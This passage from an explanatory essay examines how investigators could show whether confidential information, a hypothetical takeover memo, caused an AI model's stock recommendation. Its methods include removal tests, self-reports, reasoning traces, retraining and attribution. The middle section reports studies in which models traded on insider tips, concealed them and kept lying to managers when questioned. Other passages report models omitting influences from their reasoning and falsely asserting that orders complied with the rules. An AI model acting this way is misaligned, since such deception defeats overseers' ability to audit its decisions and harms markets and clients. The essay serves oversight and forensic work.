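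A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach a percentage to that phrase, but these figures leave at least a 35% chance that the model would have recommended Birch without the memo. On that evidence alone, a jury shouldn't find that the memo was necessary. In the Ninth Circuit, a prosecutor would only have to show that the memo was a significant factor. The memo more than doubled the rate of recommendations, which helps to show this, though it doesn't prove what happened in the run at issue.

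The result can be much stronger if the output at issue is more specific. Suppose the model advised buying 50,000 shares of Birch by Tuesday, rather than just recommending the stock. It gives that advice in 40 of 50 runs with the memo and in 2 of 50 without. The lower bound is then 0.76/0.80, or 95%. This is also the better comparison in law, since under *Lipson* the question is whether the defendant would have made the same trades on the same dates. But the investigator has to choose how to describe the output before she sees the results. If she tries 20 descriptions and reports the one with the largest gap, she will exaggerate the effect.

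### When removal gives the wrong answer

Overdetermination is the best-known problem. A model can be in the position of the analyst for whom either the memo or the glowing sales report would have been enough. Suppose the bank tests all four combinations, again with invented numbers:

| Runs recommending Birch | With the sales report | Without the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| With the memo | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
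| Without the memo | 47 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

If the bank removes only the memo, the count falls from 48 to 47 and the memo seems irrelevant. If it removes the sales report from both conditions, the memo raises the count from 8 to 45. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can show that removing the information didn't change the answer, but not that the model didn't rely on it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that deals with cases like this. Roughly, one event can be a cause of another even if the second would have happened anyway, as long as the second would have depended on the first under suitable changes to other circumstances. In the original version of their definition, the investigator may suppose there was no sales report. The recommendation then depends on the memo, so the memo is a cause. By the same reasoning, the sales report is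 a cause too.

The definition requires the investigator to base the judgment on what actually happened, because otherwise every document that could have persuaded the model would count as a cause. Suppose an agent reads the sales report at 10:30 and decides to buy 1,000 shares. It opens the memo at 10:42 and sends the order for 1,000 shares at 10:43. The memo could have led to the order, but it was not a cause, because the agent had already decided and the memo changed neither the amount nor the time. This kind of argument needs evidence of the sequence of events, which an agent's log can provide. It can't be made from a single prompt that contains both documents, because the model has both before it writes anything.

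It isn't clear whether a court would accept such an analysis as proof that the memo was a "significant factor", but the analysis answers the question in *Smith* more directly than removing the memo alone.

The secret may also be in several places. If the context includes an email in which a banker discusses the takeover, deleting the memo doesn't remove the secret. The bank has to remove both, along with any other passage that reveals the takeover. It can search for the buyer's name, the price and the project's code name, but it may miss a calendar entry from which the model could infer the plan. It can then put each passage back on its own to see which ones are enough to restore the recommendation.

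The number of runs needed to test every combination of documents grows quickly. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 50 times would take 51,200 runs. But testing documents separately can miss their combined effect. For example, one document might refer only to "Project Larch" and another might reveal that Larch is Birch. Each is useless without the other, so the bank would find no effect if it added them separately to a context with neither.

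Removing information from the prompt can itself give the model information. If the prompt still refers to "the attached memo" after the memo is removed, the model may infer that someone withheld it. Zhou and colleagues note that a user's suggestion is easy to remove without changing the task, but that a system prompt (standing instructions from the model's operator), a tool's output or the conversation history is not. In version B, an agent that finds the memo missing may search again and find something else.

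Removing the memo may itself affect the output, so the usual fix is to replace it with a false one of the same length and format. The false memo's content matters because the model may respond to the memo's general subject rather than to the secret. Suppose the model recommends Birch in 46 of 50 runs with the real memo, in 20 with no memo, and in 22 with a memo about the takeover of an unrelated company, Aspen. The last two figures are close, so the memo's absence had little effect of its own, and the real memo raised the recommendation rate by about 50 percentage points. If the Aspen memo had produced 44 recommendations, the model would have been responding to the presence of a merger memo rather than to the secret about Birch.

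A false memo reporting that the Birch talks had collapsed would be a poor comparison. The model might then recommend Birch in only 5 of 50 runs, and the effect would appear to be 82 points, but the invented bad news would account for much of that.

Two parts of the memo can have opposite effects. The takeover plan may push the model towards buying, while a notice at the top, "Restricted: do not trade", pushes it away. If these effects cancel out, the model might recommend Birch in 20 of 50 runs both with and without the memo. The memo could still have affected a particular recommendation, because when both rates are 40%, the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The model may have followed the notice in some runs and acted on the plan in others. The bank can test for this by removing the notice and the plan separately.

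### Asking the model

It would be much easier to ask the model what it relied on. To test whether this works, Zhou and colleagues told each model to end its answer with a line naming any information it had depended on, or "none", and compared that line with the result of the removal test.

Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often it credited information that had influenced its output, and how often it correctly didn't credit information that hadn't. A model that guesses or always gives the same reply scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on suggestions from users. Most rarely credited the suggestions that had influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

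An investigator can use these rates to calculate how much a model's statement should change the odds that the suggestion influenced it. The last two columns of the table give the factor by which each reply multiplies those odds.

| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Factor if the model credits the suggestion | Factor if it replies "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
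| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | about 4 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | about 2.4 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | about 1.1 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, after special training | 74% | 12% | about 6 | 0.30 |

If an investigator initially puts the probability that the information influenced the output at 50%, an admission from GPT-6.1-sol raises it to about 81%, while a denial lowers it only to 46%. An admission from that model is therefore useful evidence, but a denial provides almost none. These figures come from trivia and common misconceptions, and a model might behave differently when it has a reason to conceal the influence.

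The special training in the last row is called CREDIT. The researchers ran removal tests on a model's own answers, then trained it to end each answer with a statement that matched the result. On their main test set, this raised the scores of four small open-weight models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Instructing the models to name only information that had changed their answer, without this training, was far less effective.

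The trained models still make mistakes that would matter to the bank. One of them was wrong in about one in six responses, often because it credited information that agreed with its answer but hadn't influenced it. Of 50 false credits the researchers examined, 48 went to information the model hadn't needed. Training also barely helped with notes in the system prompt. When such a note contained the answer, one trained model nearly always followed it but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the response. The software around a model often adds documents that the user never sees, so confidential material could easily reach the model this way.

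The bank might do worse if it waited until the next day to ask why the model recommended Birch. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no particular choice could yet exist. When he later asked the models what they had chosen, they each named an option, and the answers were spread across all ten. Once an answer was in the conversation, the models stuck to it about 99% of the time and gave reasons that fitted it.

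When a model explains why it recommended Birch, it may be making up reasons to fit the recommendation it sees in the conversation history. The bank can check for this by editing the history so that the model appears to have recommended Aspen, then asking why. If the model justifies Aspen just as fluently, its explanation for Birch is poor evidence of what caused the original recommendation.

### Reading the reasoning

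Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user often doesn't see it. This reasoning has an advantage over a later explanation because the model wrote it before making the recommendation and may have been influenced by it. If the reasoning includes "Elm will bid on Thursday, so buy now", the bank will struggle to argue that the memo was irrelevant.

A model's reasoning and its final answer can disagree about whether something in the prompt influenced it. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in its reasoning but still 0.50 in its final answers. In another test, a model had to name the leader whom Ramon Mercader assassinated, and it answered "Leon Trotsky" every time. When a hidden tag in the question gave the wrong answer, Fidel Castro, the model credited the tag in its reasoning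 but then answered "Fidel Castro" and stated that it had relied on nothing. The best evidence of the tag's influence was in the reasoning, so a record of only the final answers would have omitted it.

A model's written reasoning can also omit information that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some prompts presented the hint as the result of unauthorised access to a system, which is closer to the case of the Birch memo. Claude mentioned those hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that doesn't mention the memo is therefore weak evidence that the memo didn't affect the output.

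If a developer penalises a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it. For example, a bank that penalises its model for mentioning inside information could end up with a model that still trades on that information but no longer mentions it. An investigator who wants to rely on a model's reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether training ever penalised what the model wrote there.

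The reasoning may also sound sincere and be wrong. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market that automatically rejects orders that break its rules. In one case, a model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% daily limit. It tried to sell at that price anyway and stated that the order complied with every rule. The paper also tested other models as judges of such orders. Claude Fable accepted more of the bad orders when it could read the trader's reasons, and an explicit instruction to check the rules reduced the error. If the bank uses a second model to review its trading agent, the reviewer should check the order and the records before it reads the agent's explanation.

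### The Apollo experiment

A 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is the best-known case of a model trading on inside information and denying it. It is the British study that Michael and colleagues cite. Fortune (2023) reported that Apollo wanted to develop tests that reveal when a model is deceiving its users.

In the experiment Manabat describes, OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio, with tools for researching shares, making trades and sending messages. The researchers put it under pressure in three ways. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, its searches for safer trades failed, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Then another employee sent it a tip about a coming merger, with a warning that trading on the tip was not allowed.

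GPT-4 sometimes bought the shares, hid the reason from its manager and kept up the deception when questioned, though nobody had told it to lie. Members of a British government taskforce demonstrated this at the UK's AI safety summit, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with seven open-weight models. The agents had a public recommendation to hold the shares and a private tip about the merger. The study varied the pressure and the instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless, and ran each combination 100 times. Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Of those that traded, 90.8% concealed the tip in their report, and 96.5% of those that concealed it kept up the deception when their manager asked about it directly.

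Teams did worse than single agents, trading on the tip in 68.2% of runs when three agents divided the work of gathering information, forming a strategy and deciding. They concealed the tip about as often as single agents did, and 99.8% of those that concealed it persisted. Teams also complicate the removal test. The agent that places the order may know about the tip only from another agent's summary, so the bank has to remove that summary as well.

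The models in this study were mostly older and smaller than today's frontier models, so the rates don't show how often a frontier model would trade on the Birch memo. Onyame and colleagues also kept the tip in every run and had another model judge which trades were based on it, so the rates aren't removal-test results. Some agents might have bought the shares without the tip, though the public advice to hold makes that less likely. Running the same scenario without the tip would show how many would.

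Shkolnikov objects that the original experiment gave the model the role, the goal and the pressure, so it doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. This is a fair criticism of claims about the model's character, but it matters less to the bank, because a model can trade on the memo even if it is only playing an ambitious trader.

In his own version of the scenario, he asked the trading model whether nonpublic information had reached it before the announcement, and varied whether the manager already knew the answer. When she didn't know, the models leaned further towards denial, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively worded questions and 8 with negatively worded ones. An investigator should therefore ask in several ways, and in at least one of them tell the model that she has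 the log.

Training for honesty can help. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honest behaviour, none involving insider trading, and used a smaller honest model to correct them. The share of runs in which an agent traded, concealed the tip and kept up the deception fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. However, although an honest model will disclose that it had the Birch memo, it may be unable to determine whether it would have recommended Birch without it.

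Manabat points out that Apollo's researchers knew which shares to watch because they had planted the tip. A bank investigating a suspicious trade may have 300 documents in the model's context and not know which matters. The model's reasoning and its answers to questions are most useful at this stage. If the reasoning mentions a file called "Project Larch", the bank knows to remove that file first.

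## Testing whether information from training shaped the output

In version C, the bank fine-tuned its model on the Birch memo, so the memo can't be removed by deleting text from a prompt. The exact equivalent of a removal test is to train a second model on the same data without the memo and compare the two models' recommendations.

### Training a second model without the memo

Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for language models. Even the approximations that researchers use to check other methods, which take less computation, need hundreds of retrainings. Almost no one can make this comparison for pretraining, but a bank that fine-tuned its own model can if it kept the original model, the documents and the settings.

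Testing whether the memo shaped the output takes more than one retrained model, because training is partly random. The software shuffles the documents and, when training from scratch, starts from random weights. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that retraining on identical data generally gives a different model. The test should therefore compare the range of models trained with the memo against the range trained without it.

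Suppose the bank fine-tunes one model with the memo and one without, and they recommend Birch in 62% and 50% of runs. (These numbers are invented.) Running each model 10,000 times would pin down both rates, but the 12-point gap could still come from the shuffling. So the bank trains 20 models of each kind. The averages are again 62% and 50%, and the rates of models trained on the same documents have a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95% interval for the memo's effect is then

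12 ± 1.96 × 12 × √(1/20 + 1/20)

or about 5 to 19 points. With only one model of each kind, the same formula gives −21 to 45 points, which is useless.

Chance can easily outweigh the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained small models on many random subsets of their training data, several times per subset. They then calculated

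λ = variation due to chance in training / variation due to the choice of data

The typical λ was 3.43 for an image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two small language models. Perfect predictions of each subset's effect, checked against R retrainings per subset, would show a correlation of 1/√(1 + λ/R) instead of 1. With a single retraining per subset, that is 0.48 for the image classifier and 0.85 for the language model with the higher λ. The bank's problem is harder, because removing one memo changes the training data much less than choosing a different random subset does.

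The bank can reduce the effect of chance by training models in pairs that share the same starting weights and document order. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers removed 50 training passages one at a time and repeated the process with 50 different random starts, which took 2,550 training runs for a data set of only 1,024 passages.

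Even a precise estimate describes only what models trained this way tend to do. For the one recommendation at issue, the previous section's bounds on the probability of necessity apply. With rates of 62% and 50%, the probability that the memo was necessary is between 12/62 (19%) and 50/62 (81%).

The comparison has to start earlier if the bank keeps training the agent on the agent's own trades. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems whose behaviour changes the data they later learn from. Suppose the bank trains its agent on the memo in January, the agent buys Birch in February, and the bank trains it on February's trades in March. If the bank removes the memo from the January data but reuses February's trades, the second model still learns from trades that the memo may have caused.

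### One document or a group

The takeover plan may also appear in a draft of the memo, in emails and in the minutes of a meeting. Removing only the memo from the training data might then have little effect on the output, because the model can learn the plan from the other documents. Overdetermination can therefore occur in the training data as well as in the prompt.

Suppose the bank trains 20 more models without the memo or 14 other documents about the deal, and they recommend Birch in 30% of runs on average. Removing the memo alone lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, but removing all 15 documents lowers it by 32. If the bank owed its client a duty of confidence over all 15, it should measure their combined effect, because the question is whether the takeover plan affected the trade. Public articles speculating about a bid should stay in both sets of training data, because the bank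 was free to use them.

The choice of unit can decide the case. If the unit is the group, the probability that the confidential documents were necessary is at least 32/62, or 52%, which would just meet the civil standard. But with 20 models of each kind, the 95% interval for that lower bound runs from about 42% to 61%, so the SEC would want more models.

It is also hard to be sure that a group is complete. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each fact linked two names that appeared together at least ten times in the training data. To remove the sentences supporting the facts the model had learned, the researchers deleted every sentence containing both names, and those containing only one if that name was fairly uncommon. They then trained a second model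 on the remaining text.

Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model lost 261 facts, but it also got some right that the first got wrong. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the data, it was no longer a rival answer to "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model also still got many of the removed facts right. Earlier research that Sindlinger and colleagues cite attributes this to lucky guesses about likely answers and to what a model learns from related facts.

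A secret that 30 people know should be easier to remove from the training data than a widely known fact like the capital of Poland. The bank should still ask the retrained models who the buyer is. If they can name the buyer, either the bank missed a document or the models can work out the answer, and the comparison will understate the secret's effect.

### Testing whether recall improves forecasts

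If retraining is impossible, an investigator can look for a pattern across many decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed such a test for finance researchers, who often evaluate a model's forecasts on old news. The model's training data may include what happened next, so accurate forecasts could come from memory instead of analysis. The test measures separately whether the model has this information and whether it uses it.

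To measure possession, they put a recall query to Llama 3.3 70B, whose knowledge cutoff is December 2023. The query gives a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day. The model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read the probability of each answer directly and calculated the memorisation strength

L = P(up) + P(down)

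If L is close to 1, the model commits to an outcome. If it is close to 0, the model abstains.

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day, its shares traded up by about 318%. When the researchers gave the model only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020, it assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. So if they had shown it the headline about the loan and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would have been weak evidence of forecasting skill.

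A model can commit to a wrong answer, so L alone doesn't show that it remembers what happened. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether the direction of the model's answers matched real returns. It did in the half of cases where L was higher, but they found no relationship in the other half.

#### From recall to use

To represent use, they assume that each forecast has two parts:

forecast = m + γ × L × s

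Here m is what the headline justifies, and s is the surprise, the part of the outcome that could not have been predicted from the headline. The loading γ ranges from 0 to 1 and describes how far the model's memories enter its forecasts in general. Suppose a share rose 10 points more than the headline justified, L is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. The forecast then contains 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 points of hindsight. If γ is 0, the forecast contains no hindsight, however much the model remembers. In the terms of the Birch case, L measures possession and γ measures use.

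Nobody can observe γ directly, but it should leave a trace. If memories enter the forecasts, the forecasts should match outcomes better where recall is stronger. The researchers test for this with a regression, which finds the coefficients that best fit the data:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × L + β₃ × (L × forecast) + error

The product in the third term, called an interaction, means that the outcome rises by β₁ + β₃L for each one-unit rise in the forecast. If β₃ is positive, forecasts are more informative where the model recalls more, which is evidence that γ is above zero. The full version also controls for differences in average outcome between companies and between periods.

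The regression was run on two tasks. In one, the model rated headlines as good, neutral or bad news (+1, 0 or −1), and the outcome was the next day's share return. In the other, the model read the start of a company's earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors, and predicted whether the company would invest more. The outcome was the company's capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of its assets. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

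| | Headlines and returns | Earnings calls and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Rise in the outcome per unit of forecast | 0.21 percentage points | 0.55 percentage points |
| Extra rise with one standard deviation more recall | 0.067 points (32% of the effect) | 0.065 points (12%) |
| t-statistic of the interaction, before the cutoff | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| t-statistic of the interaction, after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

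For headlines, a one-unit rise in the forecast was associated with a return 0.14 points higher where the model recalled nothing and 0.30 points higher where it was certain. The investment result is much weaker. The model rarely recalled a company's spending, with L below 0.2 in 96% of cases, and the t-statistic barely passes the usual threshold.

After the cutoff, L fell below 0.0001 in all 7,806 recall queries about dates in 2024. This is strong evidence that L measures something the model learned in training. The model's headline ratings still predicted returns in 2024, and the effect was about twice as large as before the cutoff, so hindsight can't have been the only reason they worked.

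#### What the test assumes

The disappearance of the interaction after the cutoff is weaker evidence than it seems. When L is practically zero everywhere, recall barely varies, so the regression could hardly have detected an interaction, whatever its cause.

This matters because the test assumes that share prices are equally unpredictable at every level of recall. Suppose good news typically raises a share's price by 1% on a quiet day and by 3% on a day of heavy press coverage. The model is more likely to remember the heavily covered days. A model that read each headline correctly but remembered nothing useful would still seem to forecast better where L was high, because the same "good" rating would go with a bigger price move. The assumption is doubtful for these data, since average recall peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile. An investigator could add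 press coverage and its interaction with the forecast to the regression and check whether β₃ stays positive.

Tiny differences in how the model answered the recall query still predicted companies' investment after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98, although the model can't have read about the outcomes. This is another sign that L picks up more than memory. The answers may reflect lasting differences between companies, which were harder to control for fully in this short period.

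The test can also miss heavy use, because the link between forecast and outcome doesn't always get stronger as recall increases. Gao and colleagues assume that it does, but their own equation allows exceptions. Suppose the surprises have 100 times the variance of what headlines justify, and γ is 0.5. The outcome then rises by 1 unit per unit of forecast when L is 0, by 4.8 when L is 0.1, and by only 2 when L is 1. A model that copied every outcome perfectly from memory would have a slope of exactly 1, the same as an honest forecaster. The researchers exclude perfect copying by assumption and recommend estimating the slope separately at different levels of recall to check for other exceptions.

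A positive β₃ shows that γ is above zero but not how large it is. It also describes a model's behaviour across thousands of forecasts rather than in any one of them. Kodak's L of 0.9999 is strong evidence that the model possessed that outcome, but the regression can't establish whether the memory changed its rating of the Kodak headline, which any reader would have called good news. For a single decision, the test provides evidence of a habit, roughly as a trader's record does in an ordinary investigation.

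### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to remove details that could link the input to information from training. The investigator replaces "Birch" with "Company 1", removes the dates and runs the model again. If the original recommendation depended on information about Birch from training, it should change.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is unsafe to treat the drop in accuracy after such masking as the most that memory could have contributed, as some researchers have. In the study, GPT-4o mini read earnings calls from after its knowledge cutoff and estimated the chance that a credit-rating agency would downgrade the company within a year. The model couldn't remember these outcomes, but it still predicted them better from the original text than from masked text.

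Masking removes useful information along with the cue that could prompt recall. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest cost discipline at a profitable technology company. The model can't distinguish the two cases once both texts read "Company 1 will lay off Number 1 employees".

Masking can also remove too little. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models often work out the company and the date from the remaining text. If the bank's model recognises Birch from its product range, an unchanged recommendation doesn't show whether the model used the memo. To tell whether a change comes from memory or from lost information, the bank could also mask 30 similar companies about which it held no secrets. If recommendations fall by 10 points for those companies and by 35 for Birch, the memo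 is a plausible explanation for the extra 25 points.

In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) made a similar comparison between models instead of companies, having OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 interpret economic news to forecast exchange rates. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023. If remembering outcomes had improved the forecasts, GPT-3.5 should have done worse relative to GPT-4o after September 2021, when only GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes. The gap between them didn't change significantly. This check takes little effort, but a null result from two years of volatile exchange rates can't rule out a modest effect.

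### Estimating influence without retraining

None of these tests can identify which training document was responsible. Training-data attribution is meant to do that. It estimates, for each document, how a given output would change if the developer had left that document out. The best-known method uses influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adapted in 2017:

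influence of the memo on the output = g_outputᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_memo

The terms are:

- g_memo, the gradient of the loss on the memo. It has one entry for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss on the memo would change if that weight increased slightly. Training on the memo pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
- g_output, the same list for the output under investigation, here "buy Birch".
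- H, the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training documents curves as the weights change. If it curves sharply for some weight, the other documents hold that weight firmly in place, and removing the memo would hardly move it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore gives such weights less importance.
- ᵀ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

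Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_memo = (2, 1) and g_output = (1, 3), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The influence is 1 × 2/4 + 3 × 1/1 = 3.5. If the bank trained the model on 1,000 documents, removing the memo should raise the loss on "buy Birch" by about 3.5/1,000, making that output about 0.35% less likely. A positive influence means the memo made the output more likely, and a negative influence means the reverse.

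For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so nobody calculates it in full. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three shortcuts. GradSim leaves H out and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer.

The formula estimates the effect of giving the memo slightly less weight, then scales that estimate up to removing the memo entirely. This works if training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, where small changes have predictable effects. Language models rarely meet that condition, because developers stop training earlier and the loss has a more complicated shape. The usual mathematical fixes also change what the formula measures. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, which summarises work by Bae and colleagues, practical calculations can track how a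 trained model responds to a limited adjustment, even where they fail to predict the result of leaving out a document and retraining. That response is meaningful, but a court would want to know how a model trained without the memo would behave.

### How often the scores find the right documents

Sindlinger and colleagues used their pairs of models to check influence scores against retraining. They selected grammatical patterns and facts that the full model had learned but the model trained without the relevant sentences had not. They could be fairly confident that the removed sentences were responsible for the difference. They then examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for each output.

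The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the right grammatical pattern, but for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%. For facts, it was at most 35% with a model trained on a mixed collection of texts and at most 26% with the one trained on Wikipedia.

Most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for facts in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, an example would be a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. Some of the sentences without both names may have helped, since a model that reads "Paris" more often becomes more likely to write it. In the Birch case, however, the top of the list could be full of old reports that mention Birch but contain nothing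 about a takeover.

These models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once, so chance may have affected the figures. But the task doesn't seem to be easy with larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. They also cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which TrackStar did worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding documents that state a fact. A keyword search can't replace attribution, however, because it doesn't use the model and would return the Birch memo even if the bank had not trained the model on it.

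A document that states a fact also isn't necessarily the one from which the model learned it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents supplied for the experiment. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. Attribution is therefore less reliable when a secret appears in many documents, and removing a single document also reveals less in that case.

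Yu and colleagues found two reasons for these failures. First, the important evidence is usually in a few words, and standard methods average it with everything else in the document. One sentence about the takeover in a 40-page memo would barely change the average. Second, the usual gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, which lowers the score for secrets the model has learned well. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the bank's model has learned the memo so well that it predicts "Elm" with 99% confidence, the gradient for that word is only a hundredth of what it would be without the factor.

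Removing the factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one example, a document that had taught the fact rose from 582nd of 1,000 to first after the researchers removed the factor. Until others test these corrections on larger models and ordinary business documents, a low rank for the Birch memo is poor evidence that it had no influence.

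### When the methods disagree

Experts hired by the bank and the SEC could each use a respectable method and get opposite answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity in meaning between texts, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but those that used different kinds agreed little. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning.

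Scores from a single method can also be unstable. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores of several popular methods vary considerably when only the order of the training data changes. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best at every task and that results sometimes depended on the design of the evaluation, so neither side can settle the dispute by citing a generally accepted best method.

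Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods gave negative results. The bank could run all 12 methods and submit the result that ranks the memo lowest. Someone who wants to blame a document could submit the result that ranks it highest. Sindlinger and colleagues also list unwarranted blame as a risk of relying on influence functions.

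The parties should therefore agree on the method before anyone calculates a score, and disclose every method they run. They should also test the chosen method on the kind of model and documents in dispute. For example, a neutral expert could write memos about 50 imaginary takeovers, add them to the bank's documents, fine-tune a copy of the model on the combined set, and see how often the method finds the right memo. Its ranking of the Birch memo deserves some weight if it finds 45 of the 50, but little if it finds only 12.

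An outside expert also needs access. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried using a substitute trained on the same data in place of the model itself. The substitute gave useful scores if it had the same general architecture as the original, even at a different size. Substitutes with a different architecture failed, even when trained to imitate the original's answers. All these experiments assumed that the expert had the training data. Someone who doesn't know what the model was trained on has to begin with membership inference.

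### Applying the tests to version C

Suppose the bank fine-tuned its model on 20,000 documents, and the model now recommends Birch in 62% of runs. The easiest test is to run the version from before fine-tuning, which the bank probably still has. That version recommends Birch in 27% of runs. For 30 similar companies, fine-tuning raised the average rate only from 27% to 31%. Birch's rate rose by 35 points, compared with 4 for the others, so 31 points of the increase are specific to Birch.

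Something in the fine-tuning data probably made the model favour Birch, but it may not have been the takeover plan. A favourable research note about Birch's new factory could have had the same effect. The bank should therefore ask the model, both with and without fine-tuning, for details of the plan. If only the fine-tuned version can give the exact offer price, the plan is in its weights, but this doesn't show whether the plan affected the recommendation.

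The regression by Gao and colleagues can't settle that for Birch, since it needs many cases. But if the model was also trained on memos about 300 other deals, the bank could adapt the test. For each target, the bank would ask the model whether a bid was coming, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Then it would have the model forecast the share price from public news dated before the bid. Finally, the bank would estimate whether the forecasts were better where recall was stronger. The deals should come after the original model's knowledge cutoff, or the model might remember them from the newspapers. A clearly positive interaction would suggest that the model tends to draw on what it learned from deal memos. That would make it more likely that the model used confidential information in the Birch case, but wouldn't prove it.

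Attribution is more useful for finding documents to remove. The bank can search the 20,000 documents for "Birch", "Elm" and the project's code name, add the 200 documents with the highest influence scores, and have someone read them all. The scores may help the bank find a travel schedule or a set of minutes that mentions none of the names. A wrongly listed document takes only a few minutes to read, so false alarms matter much less here than they would if the bank offered the ranking as proof.

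Retraining then provides the actual evidence. The earlier example uses 60 models: 20 trained with all the documents, 20 without the memo and 20 without the whole group. If fine-tuning each model takes 5 hours on 8 chips, the total is 2,400 chip-hours, which a bank facing an insider-trading case can afford.

If the memo entered the weights when another company pretrained the model, neither the bank nor the SEC can run this comparison. They might use an older version of the model, trained before the memo existed, but it will differ in many other ways. They might instead use a version from which the developer has tried to remove the information, if they can show that it behaves like a model that never had it.

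## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest safeguard to add for the Birch memo is an instruction such as "Do not use information about pending deals when you recommend shares." If models followed it perfectly, the bank could leave the memo in the prompt, or even in the weights, without the model using it. Courts have long had to decide whether people can follow instructions like this, and they trust some people to do so more than others.

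### Lawyers, executives and jurors

In patent lawsuits, lawyers often see the other side's secret technical documents. Courts usually order them to use the documents only for the lawsuit. But some of these lawyers also write patent applications for the same client, and what they have read could influence those applications.

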